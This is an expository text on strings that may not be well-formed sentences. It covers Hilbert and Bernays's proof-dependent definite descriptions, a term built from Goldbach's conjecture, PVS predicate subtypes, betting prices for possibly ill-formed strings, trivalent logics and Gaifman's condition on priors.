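Provability in arithmetic is different, because no program can decide it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The claim that a given program halts translates into a sentence of arithmetic, and if the program halts, a record of its run gives a proof of that sentence. If Peano arithmetic proves no false sentence of this kind, the sentence is a theorem exactly when the program halts. A program that could test whether any sentence is a theorem could therefore also tell whether any program halts.

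### Descriptions that need a proof

Some languages make proof a condition of being well-formed. The classic example concerns definite descriptions, phrases of the form "the x such that A(x)", which logicians write as ιxA(x). They cause trouble when nothing fits them. Stenlund's *The Logic of Description and Existence* (1973) compares three classical treatments. Gottlob Frege gave an empty description a more or less arbitrary object to refer to. Bertrand Russell rewrote sentences to eliminate the description, so "The present King of France is bald" becomes the claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald, which is false. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, in the first volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1934), excluded empty descriptions from the language.

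Under their rule, ιxA(x) is a term, an expression that refers to an object, only once someone has proved two things:

- existence: there is an x such that A(x);
- uniqueness: if A(x) and A(y), then x = y.

Once it is proved that exactly one thing has property A, one may use the term "the x such that A" and infer that A is true of it. "The x such that x + x = 4" qualifies, because one can prove in arithmetic that only 2 fits. "The x such that x · x = x" fails on uniqueness, because 0 and 1 both fit, and "the x such that x + 1 = 0" fails on existence, because no natural number fits. Hilbert and Bernays wanted to follow mathematicians, who in their view speak of "the thing with property A" only when it is certain that there is exactly one. Lambert (2002), in *The Hilbert-Bernays Theory of Definite Descriptions*, distinguishes this original theory from their later version, which is closer to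 Frege's.

The rule looks circular because whether a string is a formula depends on which formulas are provable, and that depends on which strings are formulas. Gratzl (2011), in *Hilbert and Bernays on definite descriptions*, avoids the circle by building the language in levels. He begins with a large language in which every description is a term, whether or not anyone has proved anything about it. This language has an ordinary recursive grammar and serves only as a numbered list of candidates. The actual construction starts from level 0, the language of arithmetic without descriptions, with axioms and rules like those of Peano arithmetic.

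To move up a level, one takes the first formula A on the list that belongs to the current language and for which the current system proves that exactly one x satisfies A(x). The next language adds the term ιxA(x) and everything the ordinary rules build from it, and the next system can infer A(ιxA(x)). One then repeats the step for further formulas. Each level relies only on proofs from the level below, so no expression has to be well-formed before it can be shown to be well-formed. When one description contains another, the inner one must become a term first. In "the y such that y + (the x such that x + x = 4) = 5", the inner phrase must be a term before the system can prove that 3 is the only value for y.

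The levels remove the circle, but Gratzl points out that the resulting set of well-formed expressions is still undecidable. A short argument shows why. Take any sentence S of arithmetic that contains no descriptions, and consider

"the x such that x = 0 and S".

Uniqueness is easy to prove, because two numbers that both equal 0 are equal. Existence is provable exactly when S is, because 0 fits the description if S holds and nothing fits it otherwise. So the phrase is a term if and only if S is a theorem, and a program that could always tell whether a string is a term could also tell whether a sentence is a theorem. As with theorems, a program can find every term by searching for proofs, but it will search forever on some strings that are not terms.

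The outcome depends on how strong the arithmetic is. Gratzl notes that the set of well-formed expressions is decidable if the rule is applied in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Its theorems are decidable, so a program can test existence and uniqueness for each description, starting with the innermost. However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any program deciding this arithmetic needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n, for some constant c above 0. Checking syntax in such a language can therefore take far longer than parsing.

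### The Goldbach term

Goldbach's conjecture, from a letter of 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reported in 2014 that they had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ by computer and found no exception. Such a check can refute the conjecture but can't prove it.

We abbreviate the phrase "the least even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" as g. Uniqueness is again easy to prove, because no set of numbers has two least members. Such a number exists if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

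If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number n is the first exception. We can confirm this with a finite calculation, by trying every way of writing n as a sum of two smaller numbers and finding two primes that add up to each smaller even number above 2. This calculation can be turned into a proof in arithmetic. If the conjecture is true, arithmetic can't prove that an exception exists unless it proves something false. So, as long as arithmetic proves only truths, g is a term under Hilbert and Bernays's rule if and only if the conjecture is false.

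A parser that ignored the rule would accept the string "g is divisible by 4" as a sentence. Under the rule, it is a sentence only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and then it may be either true or false. The string "g is even", however, must be true if it is a sentence. For both strings, someone who understands the rule is exactly as unsure whether the string is a sentence as she is about the conjecture. The next section discusses what credence to give the string itself.

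The conjecture, "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", contains no description, so it is well-formed whether or not it is true. Someone who wants to deny that there is an exception must phrase the denial this way, because "g does not exist" would not be a sentence if g did not exist.

### Carnap's objection

Gratzl reports that Rudolf Carnap conceded the rule might be convenient for practical work in a logical or mathematical system. But Carnap objected that in a language that also contains factual sentences, whether an expression is a sentence would generally depend on contingent facts.

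Suppose an astronomer wrote "The moon of Mars is smaller than ours" in 1870, before anyone had seen a moon of Mars. Asaph Hall discovered two in 1877, so the description fits more than one thing and the string is not a sentence under the rule. The astronomer could not have learned this by studying grammar or calculating. His doubt about whether the string was a sentence was empirical, whereas doubt about g is logical.

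The objection is weaker against a purely mathematical language, which Hilbert and Bernays had in mind, because only proofs matter there. But the rule also fits mathematical practice less well than they hoped. Stenlund discusses the logician Dana Scott's objection that mathematicians often use descriptions before proving existence and uniqueness. In set theory, for example, they define a function step by step along an infinite sequence and only afterwards prove that there is exactly one such function. *A Simplified and Improved Free-Variable Framework for Hilbert's epsilon as an Operator* (2011) calls the requirement of a prior proof quite impractical. Gratzl defends the requirement because it ensures that every description admitted to the language refers to something.

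Carnap's own theory makes every description well-formed. Heylen explains in *Carnap's theory of descriptions and its problems* that a description refers to a default object, chosen in advance, if it does not fit exactly one thing. Suppose the default is 0. Then "g is even" is certainly true, because g is either an even exception to Goldbach's conjecture or 0. "g is greater than 2" is true exactly when the conjecture is false. Both strings are sentences either way, so the only doubt is whether the second is true. However, g may not fit its own description, since 0 is not greater than 2. Heylen concludes that Carnap's theory does not deal adequately with descriptions of this kind.

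Stenlund keeps the idea that a term must refer, but separates it from grammar. Ordinary recursive rules define what he calls term-expressions and formula-expressions, so a program can recognise them. A term-expression is a term only if it refers to something, and a formula-expression is a formula only if it is true or false. No program can decide in general whether these conditions hold, and Stenlund thinks this is how it should be. A mathematician who is asked whether "the number n such that A(n)" is prime, and finds that there is no such number, will probably answer that the problem was not well-defined, although its grammar was perfect.

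His system also admits some strings that Hilbert and Bernays exclude. "If exactly one thing is A, then the x such that A(x) is A" is a formula in his system for every A, even if no one has proved that such a thing exists, because the second half needs a referent only under the assumption made in the first.

### Types that need a proof

Software for checking proofs has to deal with the same problem. PVS, developed at the research institute SRI International, combines a language for specifying systems with a theorem prover. Every expression has a type, such as "integer" or "real number", and every function accepts only arguments of certain types. *Subtypes for Specifications* (Rushby and Owre, 1998) describes PVS's predicate subtypes, which consist of the members of a type that have some property. For instance, the even integers are the integers i such that i = 2 × j for some integer j.

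Suppose that the function half accepts only even integers, and someone writes

for every integer i, half(i + i + 2) = i + 1.

A parser accepts this string, and an ordinary type check confirms that i + i + 2 is an integer. But the string is well-typed only if i + i + 2 is always even, so PVS generates a proof obligation that for every integer i there is an integer j with i + i + 2 = 2 × j. Taking j = i + 1 proves it. If the person had written half(i + i + 1), the obligation would have been false and the string would not have been well-typed.

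Type-checking is undecidable because the language allows any property to define a subtype. For any sentence S of arithmetic, one can define the subtype of integers x for which x = 0 and S holds, and a function f that accepts only members of that subtype. The expression f(0) is then well-typed only if S is provable. The same construction made descriptions undecidable, but with the word "the" instead of a type.

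Goldbach's conjecture gives a concrete case. Let first(n) be the smallest prime that can be added to another prime to make n, and let first accept only numbers that are the sum of two primes. The string

for every even n above 2, first(n) < n

carries the obligation to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is well-typed only given a proof of the conjecture, whereas g is a term only given a refutation.

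In practice, PVS users rarely face anything so hard. Rushby and Owre report that automatic procedures settle many of the obligations, and users prove the others interactively. Users can also postpone the proofs and keep working, and PVS then marks the affected theorems as incomplete. A user can therefore derive results from a string before she knows whether it is well-typed, as long as she records what she still has to prove.

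The obligations also reveal mistakes. Someone might specify a function max that takes any nonempty set of natural numbers and returns its largest member. PVS then requires a proof that such a function exists. Attempting the proof shows that there is no such function, because the set of all natural numbers has no largest member. Rushby and Owre mention a similar check for another specification language, Z, which reportedly found errors in every specification people had tried it on.

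Sometimes an expression needs to be well-typed only in certain circumstances. Division in PVS requires a nonzero divisor, so (x − y)/(y − x) is a problem when x = y. PVS nevertheless accepts

x = y ∨ (x − y)/(y − x) = −1

because it reads from left to right and checks the second half on the assumption that the first is false. The obligation is then to prove that y − x is not 0 when x and y differ, which is easy. If the halves trade places, the division comes first and PVS requires a proof that y − x is never 0, which is false. Rushby and Owre considered making the rule symmetric, but kept the left-to-right version because it is simpler and more efficient.

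This complicates the principle that logically equivalent sentences get the same probability. Swapping the halves of a disjunction normally doesn't change its meaning, but here it turns a sentence into a string that PVS rejects. One can apply the principle only after checking that both strings are sentences.

### Moving the condition into the formula

HOL, another proof assistant, avoids undecidable type-checking by giving functions simpler types. Hurd (2001), in *Predicate Subtyping with Predicate Sets*, compares how the two systems express the fact that a number divided by itself is 1. In PVS, one can write that x/x = 1 for every x of the type "nonzero real number". HOL's division accepts any two real numbers, so the condition goes into the formula:

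for every real number x, (x ≠ 0) → (x/x = 1).

A program can check that this string is well-typed without proving anything about x, but a user who wants to replace x/x by 1 must prove each time that x is not 0. An expression such as 1/0 is also well-formed in HOL and refers to some real number. Hurd reports that predicate subtypes catch more errors before anyone attempts a proof, but that their extra complexity has contributed to a series of bugs in PVS that made its reasoning unsound.

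*Foundations* (2020) lists three ways to treat a function that is undefined for some arguments. One can choose values for those arguments, add a special value that means "undefined", or restrict the function to a smaller domain. Carnap's default object is an example of choosing a value, and PVS restricts the domain. If one adds a special value, other operations must handle it too. For example, if x/y can be undefined, addition needs a rule for x/y + z.

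The condition for being well-defined can also be kept as a separate formula. *Rewriting and Well-Definedness within a Proof System* (2010) uses an operator that turns each formula into another formula stating that the first is well-defined. A variable is always well-defined. A function applied to arguments is well-defined if each argument is well-defined and the arguments together lie in the function's domain. For half(i + i + 2) = i + 1, the operator yields the condition that i + i + 2 is even. A program can write down this condition in one pass through the string, though proving it may be hard. The resulting conditions are always well-defined, so they don't need to be checked in turn.

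Another way to make checking decidable is to include the proofs in the string. Type-checking is decidable in higher-order logic without predicate subtypes. In *Verifiable certificates for predicate subtyping*, Gilbert (2019) explains that predicate subtypes make typing depend on proof. For example, to prove that 1/1 = 1, one must first show that 1 has the type of a permitted divisor, which requires a proof that 1 is not 0. He therefore defines a second language in which an expression carries the proofs that its types require. A program can then decide whether an expression is well-typed by checking the proofs, though whoever writes the expression still has to find them.

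### The output of a program

A person can be unsure whether a string is a sentence, even when the grammar is as simple as that of the small language, because she may not have the string in front of her. She may know only that it is whatever a certain program has printed when it halts. If the program never halts, the string does not exist.

A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on until it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, then print "p" and halt. It would output a sentence if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Its only possible output is well-formed, so the only doubt is whether it halts. If it printed ")p(" instead, we could be sure that it would never output a sentence, even without knowing whether it halts.

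No program can decide in general whether another program outputs a sentence. We can alter any program so that it prints only the sentence "p", and only when it halts. The altered program outputs a sentence exactly when the original halts, so a test for outputting sentences would solve the halting problem. If a program does output a sentence, we can confirm this by running it and parsing the output. But while it is still running, we can't tell from the time elapsed whether it will ever halt, as in a search for a proof.

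Some programs are certain to halt but take too long to run. For example, a program could compute the 10^100th digit of π and print "(p → p)" if the digit is 7 and ")p(" otherwise. Whether its output is a sentence is decidable and depends only on the digit, so someone who cannot finish the computation will be exactly as unsure about the syntax as she is about the digit. She can settle the question if she knows a practical limit on the running time. If she knows that a program halts within a million steps or not at all, she can run it for a million steps and parse whatever it has printed.

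## Assigning a probability to a string that may not be a sentence

Someone who can't finish checking whether a string is a sentence may still have to assign it a probability. The standard definitions don't help, because they assign probabilities only to sentences. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) defines a probability as a function that maps each sentence to the degree of belief that it is true. The string ")p(" is not a sentence, so under this definition its probability is undefined rather than 0.

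Theories of limited reasoners have the same restriction. Garrabrant and colleagues allow inconsistent worlds, but every sentence is still true or false in each of these worlds, and no other string has a truth value. Pettigrew requires that anything with a credence be true or false in every personally possible world.

There seems to be no published work devoted to the probability that a string is well-formed. The closest work is in linguistics, where *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) models a string of words as the result of a message and a yes-or-no variable for whether an error occurred in putting the message into words. The model gives the probability that a particular string will occur. This differs from the probability that a given string is correct, since a long correct sentence can be far less likely to occur than a short one with a mistake, but Bayes'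 theorem relates the two probabilities.

A post on the forum LessWrong considers a listener who doesn't know which of two languages she is hearing. In one, the sentence means that a man is sinking, and in the other, that he is pensive. The post recommends multiplying the probability of each meaning by the probability that the sentence is true with that meaning, then adding the results. If she gives the two meanings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the corresponding claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the sentence has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 of being true. To apply this method to a string that may have no meaning, we must first decide what the meaningless case contributes to the sum.

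The three-outcome model below makes that decision explicit. The model and its numbers are an illustration worked out here from the ordinary rules of probability, not taken from the literature.

### The string and the claim about it

Let s be the string and W the claim "s is well-formed". W is an ordinary sentence about s, and it is true or false whatever string s is. If s is ")p(", then W is false and its negation is true. But s itself is neither true nor false, and "¬)p(" is also ill-formed.

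We also need the claim T, "s is well-formed and true". We can't write T as (s ∧ W), because if s is ill-formed, so is (s ∧ W). T entails W, so T can't be more probable than W. When s belongs to the language of arithmetic, T generally has to belong to a richer language, because Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences.

The logician Dmitri Bochvar made a similar separation in the 1930s, using a third truth value for meaningless sentences. *Stone-type representations and dualities for varieties of bisemilattices* (2018) describes an operator + for logics of this type, where +A is false if A is meaningless and true otherwise. But + attaches only to formulas, so Bochvar's meaningless sentences still obey the grammar. If a string may break the grammar, we have to mention it, as W does, instead of using it.

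### Two ways to bet

Suppose a reasoner gives W a probability of 0.8 and T a probability of 0.6. That leaves 0.2 for the case where s is well-formed and false. Two tickets on s each pay 1 dollar if s is true and nothing if it is false. If s is ill-formed, the buyer gets her stake back with the called-off ticket but loses it with the other, which we can call the strict ticket.

| Outcome | Credence | Called-off ticket pays | Strict ticket pays |
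|---|---|---|---|
| s is true | 0.6 | 1 dollar | 1 dollar |
| s is false | 0.2 | nothing | nothing |
| s is ill-formed | 0.2 | the price | nothing |

The strict ticket is worth 60 cents. The fair price x of the called-off ticket has to equal its average payment, so

x = 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × x,

which gives x = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This is the conditional probability P(T | W).

The string ¬s is well-formed exactly when s is, and is then true exactly when s is false. The called-off price of ¬s is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and its strict price is 0.20. The called-off prices of s and ¬s add up to 1, as the prices of a sentence and its negation should. Their strict prices add up to only 0.8, but this doesn't expose the reasoner to a Dutch book. Anyone who buys both strict tickets from her pays 80 cents and collects 1 dollar if s is well-formed and nothing if it isn't. Together the tickets are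 a bet on W, for which 80 cents is the right price.

She does expose herself to a Dutch book if her prices don't fit together. Suppose she keeps 0.80 for W and 0.60 for the strict ticket but sets the called-off price at 0.70. An opponent can then gain 4 cents whether s is true, false or ill-formed. He buys a called-off ticket from her, sells her a strict ticket, and buys seven-tenths of a ticket on W for 56 cents. If s is true, he gains 30 cents on the first bet, loses 40 on the second and gains 14 on the third. If s is false, he loses 70 on the first, gains 60 on the second and gains 14 on the third. If s is ill-formed, the first bet is called off, and he gains 60 on the second and loses 56 on the third.

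Measuring accuracy by expected squared error gives the same two numbers. If we ignore the ill-formed case, a credence x has an expected error of 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.2x², which is smallest at x = 0.75. If we count an ill-formed string as false, the expected error is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is smallest at x = 0.60.

### What a parser's verdict changes

Suppose a parser checks s and reports only whether it is well-formed. If it accepts s, the probability of W rises to 1 and that of T to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The strict ticket goes up from 60 to 75 cents, while the called-off ticket stays at 75. If the parser rejects s, the strict ticket becomes worthless and the holder of a called-off ticket gets her money back.

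News that is purely about syntax therefore doesn't change the called-off price. In practice, parsing usually reveals more. Someone parsing a string may notice that it has the form (A → A), which would raise both prices to 1 dollar.

### Betting on the Goldbach term

The same kinds of price apply to strings about g, "the least even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes". Under Hilbert and Bernays's rule, "g is divisible by 4" is a sentence only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Suppose someone thinks the conjecture has a 2% chance of being false, and that the first exception, if there is one, is equally likely to be divisible by 4 or not. Her called-off price for the string is then 50 cents, and her strict price is 1 cent.

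She is certain that "g is even" is true if it is a sentence, because an exception would have to be even, so the called-off price is a full dollar. She is also 98% sure that it isn't a sentence, so the strict price is 2 cents. A called-off price can't measure how far to rely on a string, since it can be as high as possible even when the string probably isn't a sentence.

Other treatments of descriptions turn both "g is divisible by 4" and "g is not divisible by 4" into sentences whose probabilities depend on the translation. Russell's translation asserts that exactly one number fits the description and that it has the property. Garrabrant and colleagues use a shorthand that expands to "every number that fits the description has the property". They restrict it to descriptions that provably pick out a unique value, but the table shows the result of applying it to g anyway. Carnap's theory makes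 g refer to a default object, here 0.

| Treatment | "g is divisible by 4" | "g is not divisible by 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Called-off ticket | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strict ticket | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Russell's translation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Every number that fits" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Default object 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The strict prices agree with Russell's translation if "not" applies only to "divisible by 4". The "every number" reading gives both strings 0.99 because both are true if no number fits the description. All five rows are based on the same beliefs about the primes, so the 98-cent differences come entirely from what the string means and how the bet pays.

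The bet may also be hard to settle in practice. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, stress de Finetti's requirement that people agree in advance on what would verify or disprove an event. They prove that if nobody can ever obtain information that decides a sentence, and the buyer's stake is not returned, the only coherent price is 0. One example is a claim about both the position and the energy of an electron, on the usual view that one can learn either but not both. Goldbach's conjecture might be true and never proved. In that case, the holder of a called-off ticket on g would be entitled to a refund but could never show it, so in practice she would hold a strict ticket. A deadline would help, though the price would then depend partly on how fast mathematicians work.

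### Third truth values

De Finetti proposed the called-off bet as a model for conditionals. As Égré, Rossi and Sprenger explain in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2019), he introduced a "tri-event", C given A, in a 1936 paper. The tri-event is true if A and C are both true, false if A is true and C is false, and null if A is false. A bet on it is won, lost or called off accordingly. Égré and colleagues define a sentence's assertability as the probability that it is true, given that it is either true or false. For s, this is 0.75.

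Égré and colleagues give an example that resembles "g is even". On de Finetti's account, "If Paul is in Paris, then Paul is in France" has no ordinary truth value while Paul is in Berlin. People would still call it true, but Égré and colleagues suggest that these speakers mean it is assertable to the highest degree.

The third value can also be represented by a number. In *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), a conditional event counts as 1 if true, 0 if false, and x if void, where x is the conditional probability. This is the x on both sides of the equation for the called-off price. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) adds that a test of coherence should consider only the cases in which the bet stands. Otherwise no called-off price could lead to a sure loss, since the buyer breaks even when she gets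 a refund.

The analogy is limited because an ill-formed s leaves no sentence to evaluate, whereas "Paul is in France" is still a sentence, and a false one, if Paul is in Berlin. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used the same truth table as de Finetti for claims in quantum physics that he considered meaningless because nobody could make the measurement. According to Égré and colleagues, he regarded the third value as objective, whereas de Finetti used it to express a person's ignorance. Being ill-formed is objective in Reichenbach's sense, and the reasoner's ignorance appears only in her credence that s is ill-formed.

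Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, gives a more general method. He asks how confident an omniscient person would be in a sentence with each truth status. Her confidence would be 1 in a true sentence and 0 in a false one. For a sentence with a third status, it could reasonably be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether one regards such sentences as neither true nor false, half true, or both true and false. An ordinary person's credence in a sentence is then the average of these values, weighted by how probable she thinks each status is. Williams applies the method to sentences, such as "this patch is red" said of a borderline colour, but we can also apply it to s, which may not be a sentence, by giving the ill-formed outcome the third status.

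| Value of the ill-formed outcome | s | ¬s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| The price itself (called-off) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The first row is the strict ticket. The last row falls outside Williams's main framework because its value isn't fixed in advance, and he mentions cancelling the bet only as a further option. He also mentions Tim Maudlin, who uses a three-valued logic for paradoxical sentences but denies that the third status gives any guidance about what to believe. Maudlin's view seems right for a string known to be ill-formed. It also fits the called-off ticket, whose price no longer matters once the string is found to be ill-formed.

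For each fixed value, both the Dutch book argument and the accuracy argument still apply. Williams reports Jeff Paris's result that credences avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are weighted averages of the values at which the bets pay out. The credences and the bets must therefore use the same value for ill-formed strings. Someone who treats such strings as half true would pay 50 cents for a ticket on ")p(", and would lose the money if the ticket pays only when the string is a true sentence. *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books* distinguishes describing these averages mathematically from claiming that rationality requires them, and suggests that the Dutch book argument needs a different notion of credence or of a bet in this setting.

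The example of s supports that caution. The reasoner assigns the same probabilities to the three outcomes throughout, yet 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 are all defensible answers to how probable s is. Reporting two numbers, P(W) = 0.8 and P(T | W) = 0.75, is clearer because readers can work out the rest from them.

### Compounds with a meaningless part

If s may be ill-formed, we also have to decide how to treat a longer string that contains it. *Multiple-valued Logics* contrasts two policies. Bochvar held that a compound with a meaningless part is itself meaningless, and Stephen Kleene's "weak" rules match this policy. Kleene, who compared the third value to a computation that never halts, also considered "strong" rules, under which a compound can have a definite value even if part of it doesn't. For example, a disjunction with one true half is true regardless of the other half.

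Let A be a sentence, certainly well-formed, with a probability of 0.9, and suppose that it is independent of s. The two policies give different results for (A ∨ s):

| | Strong rules | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| False | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Strict price | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Called-off price | 0.980 | 0.975 |

Under the weak rules, the strict price of (A ∨ s) is lower than the probability of A. (A ∨ s) follows from A only if s is well-formed, so this doesn't violate the rule that one must be at least as confident of a consequence as of what it follows from. Other familiar laws fail in the same way. Classically, A is equivalent to (A ∧ (A ∨ B)), but under the weak rules the longer sentence is meaningless if B is, even when A is true.

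Bonzio and Loi (2020), in *Probability over Płonka sums of Boolean algebras*, develop a theory of probability for a logic of the weak kind, in which this law fails. They show that each such probability assignment breaks up into a family of ordinary probability assignments, each defined on a part of the structure where the classical laws hold. Their opening example is a coin that lands on its edge when two tennis players toss for serve. The players toss again, which has much the same effect as calling off a bet.

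The formation rules settle how to treat strings that may break the grammar. (A ∨ s) is a formula of the small language only if A and s both are, so one defective part makes the whole defective, as under the weak rules. When the grammar is in order but a term may not refer to anything, there is a choice of rules. Strong rules would make "2 + 2 = 4 or g is divisible by 4" true even if Goldbach's conjecture holds, so that g refers to nothing. PVS is intermediate, since it checks the second half of a disjunction on the assumption that the first is false. De Finetti used the strong rules for "and" and "or", but made a conditional null whenever either part was null. Égré and colleagues doubt that natural language follows the general rule that one defective part makes the whole defective, since a defect in a small phrase doesn't always carry over to the sentence around it.

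### A partly checked string

P(W), taken as given so far, depends on where the string came from. If someone picks five symbols at random from p, ¬, ∧, ∨, → and the two parentheses, only four of the 7⁵ = 16,807 possible strings are formulas: ¬¬¬¬p, (p ∧ p), (p ∨ p) and (p → p). A string from a printed logic book is almost certain to be well-formed, even if it is much longer.

Suppose that a typist's record suggests a 10% chance that a long string contains an error. Suppose too that there is never more than one, that it is equally likely to be anywhere, and that anyone who reads the place where it occurs will notice it. A reader checks 60% of the string and finds nothing wrong. If the string is well-formed, she was certain to find nothing. If it contains an error, there was a 40% chance that the error lay in the part she hadn't read. By conditioning,

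P(W | clean so far) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.90 / 0.94 ≈ 0.957.

After 90% of the string, the probability that it is well-formed would be about 0.989. If P(T | W) is 0.75, the strict price rises from 67.5 cents at the start to about 72 cents after 60% of the string, while the called-off price stays at 75 cents.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a faulty string always contained two errors, and missing one were independent of missing the other, the chance of missing both would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the same clean reading would raise P(W) to about 0.983.

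The assumption that errors are visible where they occur suits illegal symbols better than parentheses. Take Peirce's law without its last symbol:

(((p → q) → p) → p

Someone reading a string that lacks only its final parentheses finds no error until the end, because everything before that could be the beginning of a formula. If this were the only kind of error, reading the first 60% would give her no evidence, and she should keep her probability at 0.90. To update correctly after a partial check, she needs to know how likely each kind of error is to have appeared by that point.

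### Not knowing the structure

A reasoner may also know that some strings are sentences without having looked at how they are built. In Pettigrew's example, the sentences are A, B and C, where C is in fact (A ∨ B). The last two columns of the table add two imaginary reasoners to his example. Ann considers all eight combinations of truth values for the three sentences equally likely. Beth is sure that the sentences are either all true or all false, and gives each case a probability of 1/2.

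| What she has learned | Possibilities left | Constraint on her credences | Ann's A, B, C | Beth's A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | Any three numbers from 0 to 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| C is (A ∨ B) | 4 | C is at least as high as A and as B, and at most their sum | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| A and B exclude each other | 3 | C equals the sum of A and B | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0, 0 |

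Ann and Beth start with the same three credences, learn the same two facts, and end up with very different credences. The credences in A, B and C therefore don't determine how to revise them. Revising them also requires credences in the eight possibilities, and Pettigrew points out that his reasoner has none. She had not already given a credence to what she learns, so she can't simply condition on it.

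She could try to avoid this by adding a fourth sentence, which states how C is built, and giving it a credence from the start. Pettigrew discusses a similar proposal for a sentence stating that a hypothesis entails some evidence. He replies that a person who doesn't yet understand the new sentence would first have to learn what it says, which would raise the same problem again. He concludes that a theory of logical learning needs both conditioning on sentences one has already considered and ruling out possibilities directly. Reading the structure off a string is an example of ruling out possibilities directly.

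If A, B and C may each be true, false or ill-formed, there are 3³ = 27 possibilities at the start. Learning that C is the string (A ∨ B) leaves nine, because A and B then determine the status of C, and learning that A and B can't both be true leaves eight. The strict price of C still can't exceed the sum of the prices of A and B, since C is true only if one of them is. But it can now be lower than the price of A, because if B isn't a sentence, C isn't one either, even when A is true.

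## Choosing starting probabilities for all the sentences of a language

The example of Ann and Beth illustrates that a reasoner who wants to know how to revise her credences needs more than a number for each sentence that interests her. Statisticians call a person's starting probabilities a prior. A prior that covers every sentence of a language also determines what she should believe after conditioning on any sentence to which it gives a probability above 0.

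### Random complete theories

A first-order language has names, predicates, function symbols, and the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x", where x ranges over individual things. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in the language, it contains either the sentence or its negation. A complete consistent theory describes one logically possible world as fully as the language allows. A probability function on all the sentences amounts to a distribution over these theories, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that a theory drawn from that distribution contains it.

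Suppose all the sentences are listed as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and someone goes through the list, accepting either the sentence or its negation at each step. If P(A₁) = 0.6 and P(A₁ ∧ A₂) = 0.45, she accepts A₁ with probability 0.6 and, if she accepts it, then accepts A₂ with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. At every later step she uses the probability of the next sentence given everything she has accepted so far.

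A contradictory combination has probability 0, so she has no chance of accepting one. Her infinite list of accepted sentences is complete, and it is consistent because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them. Her overall chance of accepting Aₙ is P(Aₙ). Conversely, any random way of making these choices that never accepts a contradictory combination defines a function that obeys the probability axioms. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves a similar result for a richer logic. It also notes that the procedure is not an algorithm, because no program can determine in general which combinations are contradictory.

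The result extends de Finetti's weighted averages from a limited set of sentences to a whole language. A language can have so many complete theories that each has probability 0, just as each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses does. All of these theories describe logically possible worlds, so every such prior assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. It can represent uncertainty only about axioms and sentences that the axioms leave open.

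### Gaifman's condition

Take an endless series of coin tosses, and let H(n) mean that toss n lands heads. "Every toss lands heads" entails every H(n), so it can't be more probable than any finite number of these instances all being true. But the axioms allow probability 1 for every H(n) and probability 0 for "every toss lands heads", because first-order logic allows worlds that contain things without names. In such a world, an unnumbered toss can land tails even though every numbered toss lands heads.

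Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced a condition that excludes this. If t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on are all the names in the language, then

P(for every x, A(x)) = the limit of P(A(t₁) ∧ … ∧ A(tₙ)) as n grows.

A parallel rule sets the probability of "there is an x such that A(x)" to the limit of the probabilities of the disjunctions. In terms of random theories, the condition gives probability 0 to worlds where something has property A but nothing with a name does. Gaifman and Snir (1982) write in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* that Carnap had earlier assigned probabilities to the sentences of a much smaller language without quantifiers. They credit Gaifman with extending this to full first-order languages.

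To construct a prior in this way, one first chooses probabilities for the sentences without quantifiers. For a fair coin, any particular sequence of results for n tosses gets probability 2⁻ⁿ. The condition then determines the probabilities of all other sentences, one layer of quantifiers at a time:

- "Every toss lands heads" gets 0, because 2⁻ⁿ tends to 0.
- "After every toss, some later toss lands heads" has two layers. For a given toss, the chance of at least one head in the next m tosses is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which tends to 1. Each instance therefore has probability 1, as does any finite number of them together, so the whole sentence gets 1.

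If the coin instead has two heads with probability 1/2, the first n tosses all land heads with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ, so "Every toss lands heads" gets probability 1/2.

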